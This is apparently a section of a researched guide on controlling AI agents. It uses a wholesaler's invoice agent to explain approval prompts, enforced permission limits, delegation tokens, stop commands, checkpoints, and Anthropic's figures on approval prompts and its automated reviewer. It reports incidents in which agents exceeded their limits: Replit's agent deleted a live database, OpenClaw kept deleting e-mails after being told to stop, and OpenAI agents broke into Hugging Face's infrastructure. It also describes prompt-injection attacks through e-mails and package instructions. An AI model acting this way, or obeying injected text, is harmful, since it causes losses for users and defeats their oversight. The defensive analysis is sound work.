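The simpler one is *user confirmation*. AWS's documentation page *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that the developer switches it on for particular actions. When the agent selects one of them, the user sees the action and can only confirm or deny it. If the user confirms, the function runs as proposed. Otherwise, it doesn't run.

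The other is *return of control*, in which the agent prepares an action but leaves the firm's own application to carry it out. If the wholesaler's agent ran on Bedrock, the olive-oil payment would go like this, following the sequence in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer*:

1. The agent selects the payment function and fills in the details: the supplier, the account and £4,180.
2. Bedrock sends these to the wholesaler's application with an identifier for the request, and executes nothing.
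3. The application shows the manager a form. She changes the amount to £3,971, and the application makes the payment.
4. The application sends the result back under the same identifier, and the agent continues from there.

With plain confirmation, she could only have refused the payment and hoped the agent's next attempt would be better. Return of control also lets her take over the step completely, for instance by paying through the bank's website and having the application report the payment back.

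The agent bases its next steps on the report. In the documentation's example, an application looks up the weather in Seattle and returns "It's rainy", and the agent then suggests indoor activities. If the wholesaler's application returned only "paid", the agent could go on assuming that the supplier had received £4,180.

Letting people edit an action also creates a gap in the checks. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an employee who asks for three days off. The agent confirms that the employee has five days left and hands over the form, and the employee changes the request to 100 days. The agent's check came before the edit, so only the firm's leave system can reject the request. The wholesaler's £5,000 ceiling likewise has to apply to what the manager types as well as to what the agent proposes.

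Return of control takes more work to build, since the firm must create the editing form and handle the execution itself. It also applies to a whole group of actions, whereas developers can set confirmation for each action separately. If the wholesaler's developer puts the payment function in the same group as order look-ups, the agent will hand every look-up back to the application too. AWS's design for leave requests lets the agent read balances freely and asks for confirmation only when it books, changes or cancels leave.

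AWS recommends having a person confirm an agent's actions as a defence against instructions an attacker has hidden in the material the agent reads. How well this works depends on what the person can recognise. In the bank-details fraud, the confirmation prompt would show the right supplier, the right amount and an account number that nobody knows by heart. For the person to spot the change, the prompt would need to show the old account number beside the new one.

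An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. Chen and colleagues describe how an agent that works by mouse clicks can, after a short delay, act on a screen that has changed since it looked. Similarly, the manager might approve a payment at ten in the morning, a colleague might edit the supplier's account at eleven, and the payment might go to the new account at four. To prevent this, the harness should store the exact details she approved and require her approval again if any of them change.

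None of this helps if the agent can choose when to ask. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose listing the points where a run pauses for a person's permission or clarification in the application's specification, alongside its tools and data sources. The wholesaler can then require in advance that a person approve every change of bank details, even if the model would treat it as routine.

### Limits the agent cannot talk its way past

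The freeze at Replit seems to have relied on instructions. The agent was told to make no changes without approval, but it could still reach the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, which Masad said would prevent the error "categorically". Like the £5,000 ceiling in the wholesaler's harness, this separation works whether or not the model follows instructions. Replit also improved its rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

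Passi and Singh distinguish between *configuration*, which sets the boundaries an agent works within, and *guidance*, which tells it how to work inside them. Guidance is useful but has drawbacks. In a small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but used more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). Guidance also provides no further safeguard if an instruction fails.

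South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use an agent that books flights to illustrate the difference between telling an agent its limits and enforcing them. A traveller can give the agent her card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but then her money is safe only if the model is reliable and nobody tricks it. Or she can authorise it to buy from particular booking services that store her card securely and enforce a spending limit. They conclude that instructions in ordinary language are not reliable enough to be the only permission system, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

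They recommend limiting *resources*, such as files, databases and websites, before trying to limit *tasks*. A firm can list its resources and use ordinary software to block access to each one, whereas nobody can list every action that might count as "handling the supplier account". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) agrees that restricting access to resources is easier. This approach follows the old security principle of *least privilege*, which is to give each program only the access its task requires.

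Formal permission rules grow long and need rewriting for each new system, and few finance managers can read them. South and colleagues propose letting the user write the limit in plain English. A model then translates it into formal rules for the user to correct and approve. In their example, the user allows access to the folders about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial ones, and the model draws up the list, including an explicit ban on a folder named "financials2023". They leave open how reliably models translate such limits, and a mistranslated rule is enforced as strictly as a correct one. The user therefore has to read the list, which is easier than reading code but still takes attention.

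Permissions should also separate powers that are dangerous in combination. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns about the *confused deputy*, a program with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. The fraudster's e-mail made the wholesaler's agent a confused deputy. The agent had legitimate authority to update bank details and to pay suppliers, and the fraud needed both. If the agent can pay suppliers but cannot change their bank details, the e-mail can at most produce a request for a person to consider.

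Spending limits need the same care, because a ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the total. In the worst case, the loss before someone notices is

loss = c × r × t,

where c is the ceiling per payment, r is the number of payments the harness allows in a day, and t is the number of working days until someone notices. With c = £5,000, r = 60 (the wholesaler's 300 invoices a week) and three weeks to notice, as in Bristol, the agent could lose £4.5 million, assuming that the firm had so much in its account. A daily cap of £80,000 reduces that to £1.2 million. A separate cap of £1,000 a day on payments to recently changed accounts would keep the losses from this particular fraud to £15,000. Halving t halves all of these figures, so faster inspection and tighter limits can partly substitute for each other. The caps have a cost, though. On a busy day an honest supplier waits for its money, and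 if that happens often, somebody will raise the cap and perhaps forget to lower it.

Credentials can carry a time limit as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but granting access to high-stakes systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. A time limit also restricts how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But a short-lived credential would expire during a 36-hour run like those at Monks, and if a program renews it automatically, nobody has to reconsider whether the agent should keep its access.

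### Handing permissions to a sub-agent

Agents increasingly split a job and pass the parts to other agents, so the permissions have to be passed along with the work. A payment service, for example, must be able to identify who authorised a request and on whose behalf.

South and colleagues propose a *delegation token*, a digital permit that the user signs. It refers to the identities of both the user and the agent, and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. They build on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one service read a person's data from another without her password, as when a calendar service reads a traveller's bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth suits agents badly without such changes. Either the agent reuses the person's own token, so that a bank, for example, cannot tell the agent from the person, or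 it holds a key that gives broad access and never changes.

When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only a subset of the agent's permissions, which is called *attenuation*. For example, the wholesaler's main agent might ask a sub-agent to sort out the olive-oil account, which requires only one supplier's records.

*CAPMAS* (2026), a design for large groups of cooperating agents, enforces attenuation with tokens known as Macaroons. Each token carries a list of restrictions and a code calculated from them. The calculation uses a one-way function H, which is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse, and a secret key k that only the issuing service holds:

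s₀ = H(k, "supplier records, this week")
s₁ = H(s₀, "olive-oil supplier only")
s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

The main agent holds s₀. To delegate, it adds the restriction "olive-oil supplier only", calculates s₁, and passes on the list with s₁ but not s₀. The sub-agent can add "read only" before it passes the token further, but it cannot remove "olive-oil supplier only", because that would require s₀, which it cannot work out from s₁. When someone presents the token, the service recalculates the codes from k and rejects any list that doesn't produce the right one. An agent can narrow a token without contacting a central server, which saves time when there are many agents.

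The mathematics guarantees that permissions only shrink, but not that the initial permissions were sensible. *CAPMAS* acknowledges that macaroons can't determine which permissions a request in ordinary language warrants, so it adds a separate step that selects them from the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this selection may depend on a model. If the model grants too much at the start, every later token may be too broad, and each will pass the check.

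Attenuation also doesn't limit what several tokens allow in total. If the main agent may spend £5,000 and gives three sub-agents a token for £5,000 each, no token exceeds the original, but together they allow £15,000. The payment service has to keep a running total against the original permission. Separate permissions can also combine to bring back the confused-deputy problem, for example if one sub-agent may edit bank details and can pass its results to another that may make payments.

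Some designs therefore also restrict delegation itself. *Overlaying Governance* describes permissions that an agent can pass on only a fixed number of times, and others that are valid only if several people approve them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests requiring a separate permission to grant permissions, since an agent that matches invoices well may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require every delegation step to reduce what the agent may do, and recommends time limits.

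Where a system stores permissions also matters, because if they are listed in the model's instructions, text in any e-mail the agent opens could persuade the model to ignore them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reviews CapScope, a system that first uses trusted input to set the maximum permissions for the whole task. It then keeps each agent's permissions outside the text the model sees and checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

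Much of this exists only as proposals or prototypes. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegation that a service could verify cryptographically. For now, a firm like the wholesaler may do better to give sub-agents read-only access and let only one agent use the payment tool.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

The table below applies these mechanisms to the wholesaler's agent. The harness enforces every limit in the table. The amounts are illustrative, and the manager would set the real ones from the firm's own invoices and revise them after each audit.

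| Resource | What the agent may do | What the harness blocks or holds | Who can go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery records | Read them | Any change | Warehouse staff correct the records |
| Supplier bank details | Read them and propose a change | Any edit | The manager, after ringing the number in the old contract |
| Payments up to £1,000 | Request them for the four o'clock batch | Any amount above the quantity delivered times the agreed price | The manager, who sees the list before the batch goes |
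| Payments from £1,000 to £5,000 | Fill in a payment form | Every payment, until the manager edits or approves the form | The manager |
| Payments over £5,000 | Draft them | Every payment | The manager and a director, who pay through the bank |
| Total spending | Up to £80,000 a day, of which £1,000 to accounts changed in the past month | Anything above either cap | The manager, for that day only |
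| E-mail | Write to suppliers at addresses on file | Messages to new addresses | Any member of the accounts staff |
| Sub-agents | Give read-only access to one supplier's records until 6 p.m. | Access to payments, and any further delegation | The manager |
| The agent's own limits and logs | Nothing | Every attempt to change them | The manager, from an account that the agent cannot use |

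## What happens when someone presses pause or stop?

Suppose the wholesaler has not yet set any of these limits, and its harness sends each payment as soon as it can, as in Bristol. On Friday morning a colleague loads last year's price list by mistake. The agent has split the week's 300 invoices among three sub-agents, and they start paying suppliers the wrong amounts. The finance manager notices and presses stop.

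Pressing the button only sends a message. Several pieces of software have to act on it before the payments stop, and any one of them can fail while the others work.

### The path of a stop command

A stop order has to reach the harness, because the harness executes the tool calls. A button in the harness's control panel can send the order there directly, and the harness can then check for it before running each call. Typing "stop" into the conversation is less reliable because some harnesses treat it as more text for the model, which receives it only after the current call has returned and may not act on it.

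In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can clear inboxes and manage calendars, began rapidly deleting the e-mails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. She had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. Presumably she could only send the agent messages from her phone, but could end the program itself at the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records an attempt to delete them despite commands to stop.

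Yue called it a "rookie mistake" because she had tested the agent on a small inbox and then released it on her full one. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects". In *compaction*, the harness replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so that the record fits into the limited amount of text a model can take in. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer has the instruction. A request to stop that exists only in the conversation could disappear in the same way.

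Once the harness receives the pause or stop order, it must either let the current tool call finish or cut it off. Cutting off a look-up does no harm. But if the harness drops its connection after the bank has received a payment request and before the reply arrives, the bank pays and the log shows a call with no result. Somebody then has to ask the bank what happened. Letting the call finish avoids this and usually takes a second or two. But if the tool pays suppliers in batches, finishing the call could mean paying sixty more of them.

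The harness then saves the state of the run, including the record of tool calls, the list of matched invoices and the payments still waiting, so that someone can resume the run and find out what went wrong. A firm also needs to keep records when it retires an agent for good. An adviser in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends archiving the agent's prompts and guardrails, and deactivating the agent rather than fully removing it.

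Sub-agents may run as separate programs, perhaps on other machines, so halting the main agent may not halt them. It may not cancel scheduled jobs either, such as an automatic retry of a failed payment or an e-mail set to go out at six. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, imagines this happening in a military logistics system. The operator withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. To avoid this, the harness should keep a register of everything a run has started and wait for each item to confirm that it has ended, not just that it has received the order.

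Withdrawing credentials is the fallback for anything missing from the register, because a forgotten sub-agent can't pay anyone without a valid login. An agent may have several kinds of credentials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC counts API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants, SSH keys (for logging in to remote machines) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius".

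Withdrawing a token may not stop an agent immediately, because some services accept a token if its signature and expiry date are valid, without checking whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A sub-agent can keep using a withdrawn token at these services until it expires. Shared keys cause a different problem, because revoking one stops every agent that uses it, including those doing useful work. Another adviser in IT Brew recommends giving each agent its own key, which the firm can disable on the provider's platform.

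The order of these steps also matters. If the harness revokes its only bank login first, it can no longer log in to cancel payments the bank has accepted but not yet sent. The clean-up needs a separate credential that the agent never holds.

By this point no new instructions are leaving the wholesaler, but other systems may still be processing earlier ones. A Gulf News opinion article that also uses a payment agent as its example points out that stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, and that a quiet dashboard can make a problem look finished while connected services are still processing the instruction. The manager has to sort Friday's payments into those still waiting at the wholesaler, which she can delete; those the bank has accepted but not sent, which it may agree to cancel; and those that have reached a supplier. She should also check whether any payments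 have triggered further actions, such as a supplier's software releasing the next delivery.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough counterpart for AI agents.

| Category | On a machine | On an agent | When the wholesaler might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | End the programs, block the network and revoke credentials without waiting | A thief is directing the agent |
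| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut power | Finish or cancel the current call, save the state, clear the queue, then revoke credentials | The agent is using the wrong price list |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave power on | Start no new calls, but keep the state and the credentials | The manager wants to check one invoice |

In the terms used so far, category 2 is a pause and the other two are stops. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risks. Cutting the power at once can be dangerous, because an electromagnet that loses power drops whatever it is lifting. Similarly, a category 0 stop at the wholesaler may leave the harness with no record of some payments the bank has made.

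A machine's moving parts usually depend on one power supply, whereas an agent depends on the model, the network and its credentials, and cutting each one stops something different. Cutting off the model ends the loop because no further tool calls are made, although calls already in progress continue. If the harness loses the network, it can't send new payments, but it also can't check with the bank on earlier ones. Withdrawing the credentials blocks access to the bank, but the agent can still edit any file that doesn't require a login.

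The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately, which may mean restricting network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports this as advice to always be able to "pull the plug". The NCSC also warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, because these can be bypassed or prove insufficient in higher-risk settings.

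Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws on other industries to distinguish four patterns of interruption. Anyone can halt an escalator with one button. A process plant needs a sequenced shutdown, and a railway is a network in which stopping one part affects the rest. Perez puts agents in a fourth, distributed pattern, because several parties share control of them, a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere, and a capable system might work around a stop. The wholesaler's agent is probably closest to the process plant, as its main danger is being shut down in the wrong order.

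### Why a resumed agent may pay twice

To continue after a pause, an agent needs a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of its state. In LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, the developer divides a workflow into steps called nodes, and the framework saves a checkpoint as the run moves from one node to the next. A node can also pause in the middle to wait for a person's answer. According to LangGraph's documentation, the node starts again from its beginning when the run resumes, so any code before the pause runs a second time.

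Suppose a developer at the wholesaler puts payment and a question to the manager in the same node:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint in which the olive-oil invoice is matched and unpaid.
2. The node asks the bank to pay £3,971, and the bank pays.
3. The node pauses to ask the manager whether to write to the supplier about the two missing cases.
4. She answers on Monday. The framework loads the checkpoint and starts the node again.
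5. The bank receives a second request for £3,971.

Nothing in the sequence has malfunctioned. The developer could prevent the second payment by moving the payment step after the question or giving it its own node, so that the framework saves a new checkpoint once the payment is complete. This still leaves a short gap between the bank making the payment and the framework saving the checkpoint. If the program crashes in that gap, the saved state lists the invoice as unpaid.

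LangGraph's documentation therefore also recommends making such operations *idempotent*, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Marking an invoice as paid is already idempotent. A payment becomes idempotent if the harness attaches a unique key to the request and the payment service stores that key. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first without moving money again.

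The harness must derive the key from the invoice, because generating a new key on each attempt gives no protection. Some payment services also delete keys after about a day, so a key may not last through a weekend pause. The agent may also request a different amount the second time. LangGraph lets developers wrap such steps so that it saves and reuses their results instead of calling the model again.

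Even an accurate checkpoint can go out of date while an agent is paused. In Leeds, the staff paid two urgent invoices by hand during the pause, but the saved state still lists both as unpaid. An idempotency key won't stop the agent from paying them again, because the manual payments never had one. Before the agent resumes, the harness has to fetch the bank's records and correct the list. Someone should also check that the original fault is fixed, since an agent that resumes with last year's price list will keep overpaying.

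Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who may approve a restart, and finishing the checks on open transactions before restarting. Legal rules give little help with this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

### Undo and its limits

Some of Friday's mistakes are easy to reverse. If the agent overwrote a supplier's record, the wholesaler can restore the previous version. This is fairly safe, but restoring the entire database to its state at nine o'clock would also erase the deliveries the warehouse has entered since.

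Restoring files doesn't reverse effects outside the firm's own systems, such as payments. For those, the firm needs *compensating actions*, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. The database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem formalised this in *Sagas* (1987) by breaking a long transaction into steps and pairing each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed ones, starting with the most recent. They acknowledged that this doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, since others may have acted on it in the meantime.

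Say the agent paid the olive-oil supplier £209 too much, marked the invoice as settled, and e-mailed the supplier that the account was clear. Working backwards, the manager sends a correction, reopens the invoice and asks for the £209 back. With a regular supplier, she can probably deduct it from the next bill. A supplier that has gone out of business may never repay, and a fraudster won't. The supplier has also already read the first e-mail and may have shown it to its bank, which the correction can't undo.

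Compensating actions can also fail or run twice. If the harness crashes halfway through a list of refund requests and restarts from the top, some suppliers will get two, so these requests need idempotency keys too. A person should check the refund list before any requests go out, because if the agent compiles it using the same wrong price list, it will miss the overpayments and may demand money from suppliers it paid correctly.

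### How many payments go out before the stop works

The earlier formula for the worst-case loss measured time in days. With an agent that someone is watching, minutes and seconds matter:

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect) + items already queued

Suppose the three sub-agents together make 40 payments a minute. The manager takes 3 minutes to notice the error and 30 seconds to decide, the stop takes 20 seconds to work, and 25 payments are in a queue that the stop doesn't reach:

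40 × (3 + 0.5 + 0.33) + 25 ≈ 178

More than half of the week's invoices, 178 payments, go out after the error begins. Of these, 120 go out before the manager notices the error, 20 during the decision to stop the system, and 13 while the stop takes effect. An instantaneous stop button would prevent only those 13 payments, while an alert that let the manager notice after one minute would prevent 80.

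A cap of 5 payments a minute saves more than either, but its effect depends on where the firm puts it.

| Arrangement | Sent before the stop works | Sent afterwards from the queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 153 | 25 | 178 |
| Cap on the agents' requests; the stop misses the queue | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Cap where payments leave the queue; the stop clears the queue | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Cap where payments leave the queue; the stop misses the queue | 19 | 159 | 178 |

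In the last row, the agents keep requesting 40 payments a minute and the cap only makes the payments wait in a queue. If the stop never reaches the queue, all 178 still go out, over about half an hour. Capping the agents' requests instead keeps the queue from building up. At 5 a minute, 300 invoices take an hour rather than the seven and a half minutes they take at 40, but suppliers won't notice the difference.

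Noticing a problem can take far longer than three minutes. In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber skills, about 700 OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Outsiders who spot a problem can contact the firm responsible if they know whose agent it is. The NCSC advises firms to make their agents' activity as easy as possible for outsiders to identify as theirs, according to Professional Security.

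The response can be much quicker when the people running the agents are watching for trouble. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during one of its own cyber evaluations. Eurasia Review reports that the institute ended the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

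An hour would be too long for the wholesaler, whose run would be over by then. An OpenAI rule that Gulf News describes would also be too slow. After one of its most severe alerts, the company is supposed to pause the activity concerned unless the staff on call can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. At 40 payments a minute, half an hour is enough for 1,200 payments, or four weeks of invoices. The default is still a good one, because activity halts if nobody answers. For payments, the harness would have to pause within seconds and ask afterwards, so false alarms would delay some legitimate payments. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* lists signals that a monitoring gateway could look for, such as a spike in the rate of calls, an unusually large data transfer, or repeated refusals of permission.

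People can also hesitate to press a working stop button. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Perez points out that the button was marked and that nobody needed permission to press it. In Bristol, where the clerk needs a director's consent, a long delay is even more likely.

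### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 showed how much a slow stop can cost, although it involved ordinary trading software rather than AI. According to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the following year, Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function the firm no longer used. The new orders activated that function, and it kept sending orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests.

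While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight could have noticed the error earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to it. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When staff did respond, they tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse because those servers then activated the old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through such an incident. With losses mounting that fast, staff should have disconnected the system from the market before looking for the cause.

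Halting the orders didn't end Knight's losses. By then it owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It still had to close both positions. The wholesaler would have a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because it would still have to ring 178 suppliers after switching off the agent.

### Testing the stop before it is needed

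A firm can find many of these faults in advance by stopping the agent on purpose. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes *stand-down drills*, in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and has stopped all activity. Agents would not get system access until they had passed. The article also calls for drills that cover agents working as a team, because about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing those agents one at a time could have missed what they did together.

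Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests a procedure for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a vendor, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

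The wholesaler could run this on a copy of its system in an afternoon:

1. A technician connects the copy to a dummy bank, starts the agent and its three sub-agents on old invoices, and schedules an e-mail for an hour later.
2. The clerk who would be on duty presses stop, without advance warning of when or why.
3. The manager looks in the dummy bank's records for payments that arrived after the stop, and waits to see whether the e-mail goes out.
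4. The technician tries each of the agent's old credentials.
5. They resume the run and count the payments for each invoice.

Timing the steps would give the firm real figures for the harm formula. The third step matters most, because the dummy bank's records don't depend on what the agent reports about itself. But the dummy bank can't show how quickly the real bank cancels a payment, so the firm might also try to recall a £1 payment to one of its own accounts.

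These proposals come from opinion articles and rest mainly on reasoning from incidents. Perez provides some broader evidence that the technical ability to stop is often missing. The study reviewed about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of those. Where a stop had been possible in principle, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational and economic harms, legal or institutional authority was mostly what was missing. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are approximate.

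A drill also needs someone with the authority to press the button. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance advised deciding before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it.

Buyers can't always tell from public documents whether a product has a suitable stop. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues) records what developers disclose about 30 agent products. For some products that act autonomously, it found no documented way to stop a run, though they may have a working button that nobody described. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A wholesaler that bought such a platform would have Bristol's problem from the first day, because it would have to halt all its agents to question one payment.

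## What do people do when an agent asks for their approval?

People usually press stop only after something has gone wrong. An approval prompt appears before the agent acts, but it only helps if people read it. In August 2026, Anthropic published detailed figures on whether they do.

The figures concern Claude Code, which until then had by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. A programmer who told it to repair a web shop might be asked to approve running the tests, then installing a missing package, then deleting a temporary folder, and so on. Anthropic was announcing a new default, auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps too.

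### Commands, plans and settings

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93% and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. When Claude Code proposes a plan for the work, users reject it 39% of the time.

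Many users had already switched off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules are narrow, but 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

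The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. The most impatient users were largely missing from the count, and rules had let many routine commands run without a prompt. The rate was still 97%, although both of these should have lowered it.

### One dangerous command among many

For the blind study mentioned earlier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do what looked like ordinary coding work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

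The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

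A firm that kept both safeguards would have stopped only six more commands than one that used the automated reviewer alone, so a person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a reasonably good automated check.

The software developer Simon Willison replied on his blog the next day that auto mode would still have let through the other 11%, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He accepts that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them behave safely. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before it runs the tests. The helper steals data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather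 run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, as with the limits in the wholesaler's harness.

How much the 11% matters depends on how often dangerous requests occur and how much harm they do. The experiment's rates may not carry over to the wholesaler, but if they did, and one in a thousand of its 1,200 weekly tool calls were dangerous, a clerk who performed like the testers would let through about one dangerous call a week. The automated reviewer would let through about one every eight weeks, which is still too often for payments that the firm can't get back.

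The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one planted command and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Fatigue can't explain why people missed five out of six dangerous commands early in a session, before they'd had much time to tire.

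Anthropic's testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. A programmer whose machine held her only copy of a customer database might read approval requests more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending e-mails and buying things. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and the third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

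The group that approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach than the group with rules, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. Each estimate is uncertain by about 12 points, so the results don't establish whether people or the automated reviewer did better, but people didn't do far worse. The group with rules wrote 140 of them, four each, which implies 35 people and 245 cases of overreach. It stopped about 40% of these cases, since 148 went ahead. The group that approved each action therefore stopped about 60%, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

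The tasks differed in ways that could explain the gap. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so anyone who checked soon found one. The participants also judged everyday actions instead of shell commands, and they had just practised on examples. Anthropic's study had a single bad command among dozens of routine ones, which is closer to what users normally face.

Yan's results also suggest that people don't necessarily read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked less. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent most decisions back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead.

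### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. Its safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database counts as 7, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

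These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Users also chose their own mode. If people working on live databases kept manual approval because their work was risky, their sessions would contain more serious harm even if both safeguards worked equally well.

Two outside firms tested the reviewer against attacks. After Apollo Research showed Anthropic where the reviewer failed, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models.

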